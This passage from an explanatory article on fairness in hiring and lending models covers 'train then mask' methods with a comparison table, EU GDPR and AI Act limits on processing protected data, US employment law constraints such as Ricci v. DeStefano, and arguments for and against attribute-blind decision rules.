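The method treats one input at a time, so several inputs that each pass the test could still reveal race when combined. It also keeps whatever helps predict the labels, which may include prejudice if the labels are biased. Sharma's employer, the lender Upstart, funded the research, has applied for patents on some of the methods, and has a commercial interest in keeping useful proxies. Isley and colleagues' rubric selects inputs for their relevance to the job rather than altering proxies afterwards.

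### Training with the attribute and then masking it

Another way to limit proxy effects is to train a model with the protected attribute and then give everyone the same value of it when the model makes predictions. A 2021 IZA World of Labor article on models that profile unemployed people describes replacing variables such as gender with the population average at this stage. According to the article, this reduces both predictive power and the risk of discrimination.

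Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, call their version "train then mask". They train a model with the attribute, then set that attribute to one value for everyone and choose the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy on held-out data. The table shows a linear model's selection gap between groups in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and attribute | Attribute used | Removed before training | Masked after training |
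|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 17.0 (82.5%) | 16.3 (82.4%) | 9.2 (82.3%) |
| German, age | 26 (75%) | 23 (73%) | 19 (74%) |
| COMPAS, race | 35 (76.8%) | 22 (76.5%) | 20 (76.6%) |

Masking reduced the gap more than removal did on all three datasets, with little effect on accuracy. Unlike a rule that forces selection rates to be equal, it can also help a group that does well despite discrimination. Ghili and colleagues give the example of a college that admits a protected group at a higher rate because its members have higher test scores, but rejects some members even though it would admit identical applicants from the other group. Equalising the admission rates would make this discrimination worse.

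Their proof requires the attribute to affect everyone in a group consistently. If a year's experience raises men's scores but lowers women's, the ranking of applicants depends on which gender value the developer chooses for everyone. When the researchers tested a neural network that did not meet this requirement, masking still reduced the gap but changed the order of some people within the same group.

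Masking removes the labellers' bias that the model attributes to group, but not the bias it attributes to other inputs. Ghili and colleagues treat the full model's ranking of people within a group as fair, so their method cannot correct a prejudice that affects this ranking. For instance, if the labellers in the worked example penalise people from the east regardless of group, the model gives group no weight, so setting everyone's group to the same value does not change the gap between the groups' average scores.

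### European limits on protected data

Reweighting, equal opportunity and masking all need data on people's groups, at least during training. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and health. Sex and age are not on the list, so European developers can usually test for sex bias more easily than for racial bias.

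The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to examine their data for bias and take steps to prevent it. *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) explains that Article 10(5) lets developers process special categories of data if this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must also control access to the data, not pass it to anyone else, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

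A developer without data on ethnicity might try to guess it from surnames and postcodes. Papageorgiou argues that the GDPR still applies, because European court rulings have treated information as sensitive if someone can infer a sensitive fact from it. On this reading, the guess counts as sensitive data even if it is wrong, and a postcode used to infer ethnicity can count too. Some legal scholars want a narrower definition, because modern software can infer something sensitive from almost anything.

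Some methods use no group data. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes training that concentrates on whichever people the model currently serves worst. It warns that these may mostly be misclassified or unusual cases rather than members of a disadvantaged group. Biased labels make this worse, because if recruiters rejected a suitable woman and the model rejects her too, her rejection counts as a correct prediction and the training will not concentrate on her.

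### American limits on using the attribute

US employment law generally allows employers to measure differences between groups, but restricts how they can correct those differences. Title VII forbids employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on job-related tests because of race, sex or another protected attribute. If a court treated a hiring model as such a test, an employer could not use a cut-off of 0.40 for group B and 0.50 for group A, even to correct a known error in the labels.

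Discarding a test's results can also be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had outscored minority candidates. The Court held that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact before it discards results because of race.

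The law is less clear on methods that use the protected attribute in training but not in the finished model. Sharma says it is not settled whether developers may use group data this way. Jiang and Nachum argue that reweighting is legally safer than changing labels, which someone might call training on falsified data.

Lenders often lack data on applicants' race because US credit rules generally prevent them from asking about it outside mortgage lending. Many estimate race from names and addresses, but these estimates can hide an input that is a proxy for race. Suppose the estimates give members of a group a 90% chance of belonging to it and everyone else a 10% chance. If 95% of the people with a certain input value belong to the group, the estimated share will be 86%, which may be below the lender's threshold for a proxy.

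Rejected applicants can still sue over disparate impact, but federal enforcement has weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and a year later the Justice Department issued an opinion against the EEOC's guidelines. Employers now face less federal pressure to look for unequal results, but they still risk claims of disparate treatment if they use race or sex in a correction. This gives them a reason to prefer models that don't use race or sex, whether or not those models are fairer.

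### Arguments for and against blind rules

Rules that ignore protected attributes have advantages. Two people with otherwise identical files get the same decision, and applicants do not have to trust a firm's promise to use information about race only to help. Data that nobody collects cannot leak or be put to a worse use later. Wang and colleagues note that some people hide their gender when applying for jobs in fields dominated by the other sex, because they fear discrimination. Racial categories also vary between places and over time, so a correction may classify people in ways they would reject.

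Another argument is that most group-based corrections rest on assumptions nobody can verify from the labels. If a firm assumes that two groups are equally suitable and is wrong, its correction will treat individual applicants unfairly. Höltgen and Oliver's results also suggest that deleting the attribute often narrows the selection gap with little downside and without any such assumption.

Critics of blind rules mainly argue that they do nothing about prejudiced labels or proxies and make both harder to detect. At St George's, the lack of data on applicants' race helped to hide the discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require firms to collect and disclose data on protected groups, or could allow only approved kinds of discrimination rather than banning particular attributes. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, an article named after the 2023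 Supreme Court ruling against race-conscious university admissions, suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on how much power a proxy may have. Under its proposal, plaintiffs would have to show that a less discriminatory model exists, provided they can get data to test one.

The arguments for excluding protected attributes are stronger for decisions than for audits. A firm can keep race out of its hiring model and still let an independent auditor compare the results by race, using data the recruiters never see. But the auditor also needs a trustworthy measure of the outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues had data on race, but the health-care algorithm looked fair until they compared patients' illnesses instead of their spending.
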